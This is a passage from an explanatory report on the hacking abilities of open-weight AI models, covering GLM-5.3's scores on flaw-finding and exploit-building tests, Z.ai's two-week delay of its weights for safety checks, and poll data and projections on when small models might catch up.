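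The open models were further behind at exploiting bugs than at finding them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than any closed model in Z.ai's own comparison. On a test of building exploits, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The same article describes a joint test by the US and British institutes in which another leading open model, Kimi K3, achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20.

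Z.ai was worried enough about GLM-5.3 to delay publishing its weights. It set aside two weeks for safety checks and let selected security partners use the model first, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen of Reuters knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. The release was staged, like GPT-2's seven years earlier, but the pause was much shorter and the danger more specific. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, cite the release as an example of good practice.

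There is little sign so far that the spread of these abilities has harmed the public. Epoch AI compared polls from June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls can miss attacks on companies and governments, and the September poll came only weeks after GLM-5.3's launch.

None of these figures is for a small model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Small open models took 17 months to match GPT-3.5 and about two years to match GPT-4 on science questions. At that pace, a model that fits on a laptop would match Mythos Preview between September 2027 and April 2028, though it could take longer because building exploits requires long, careful work. A much larger open model would almost certainly match it first, and the small model's developer could then say, with some justification,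 that equally capable models were already available. But until the small model's release, only people with a server full of chips could have run them.
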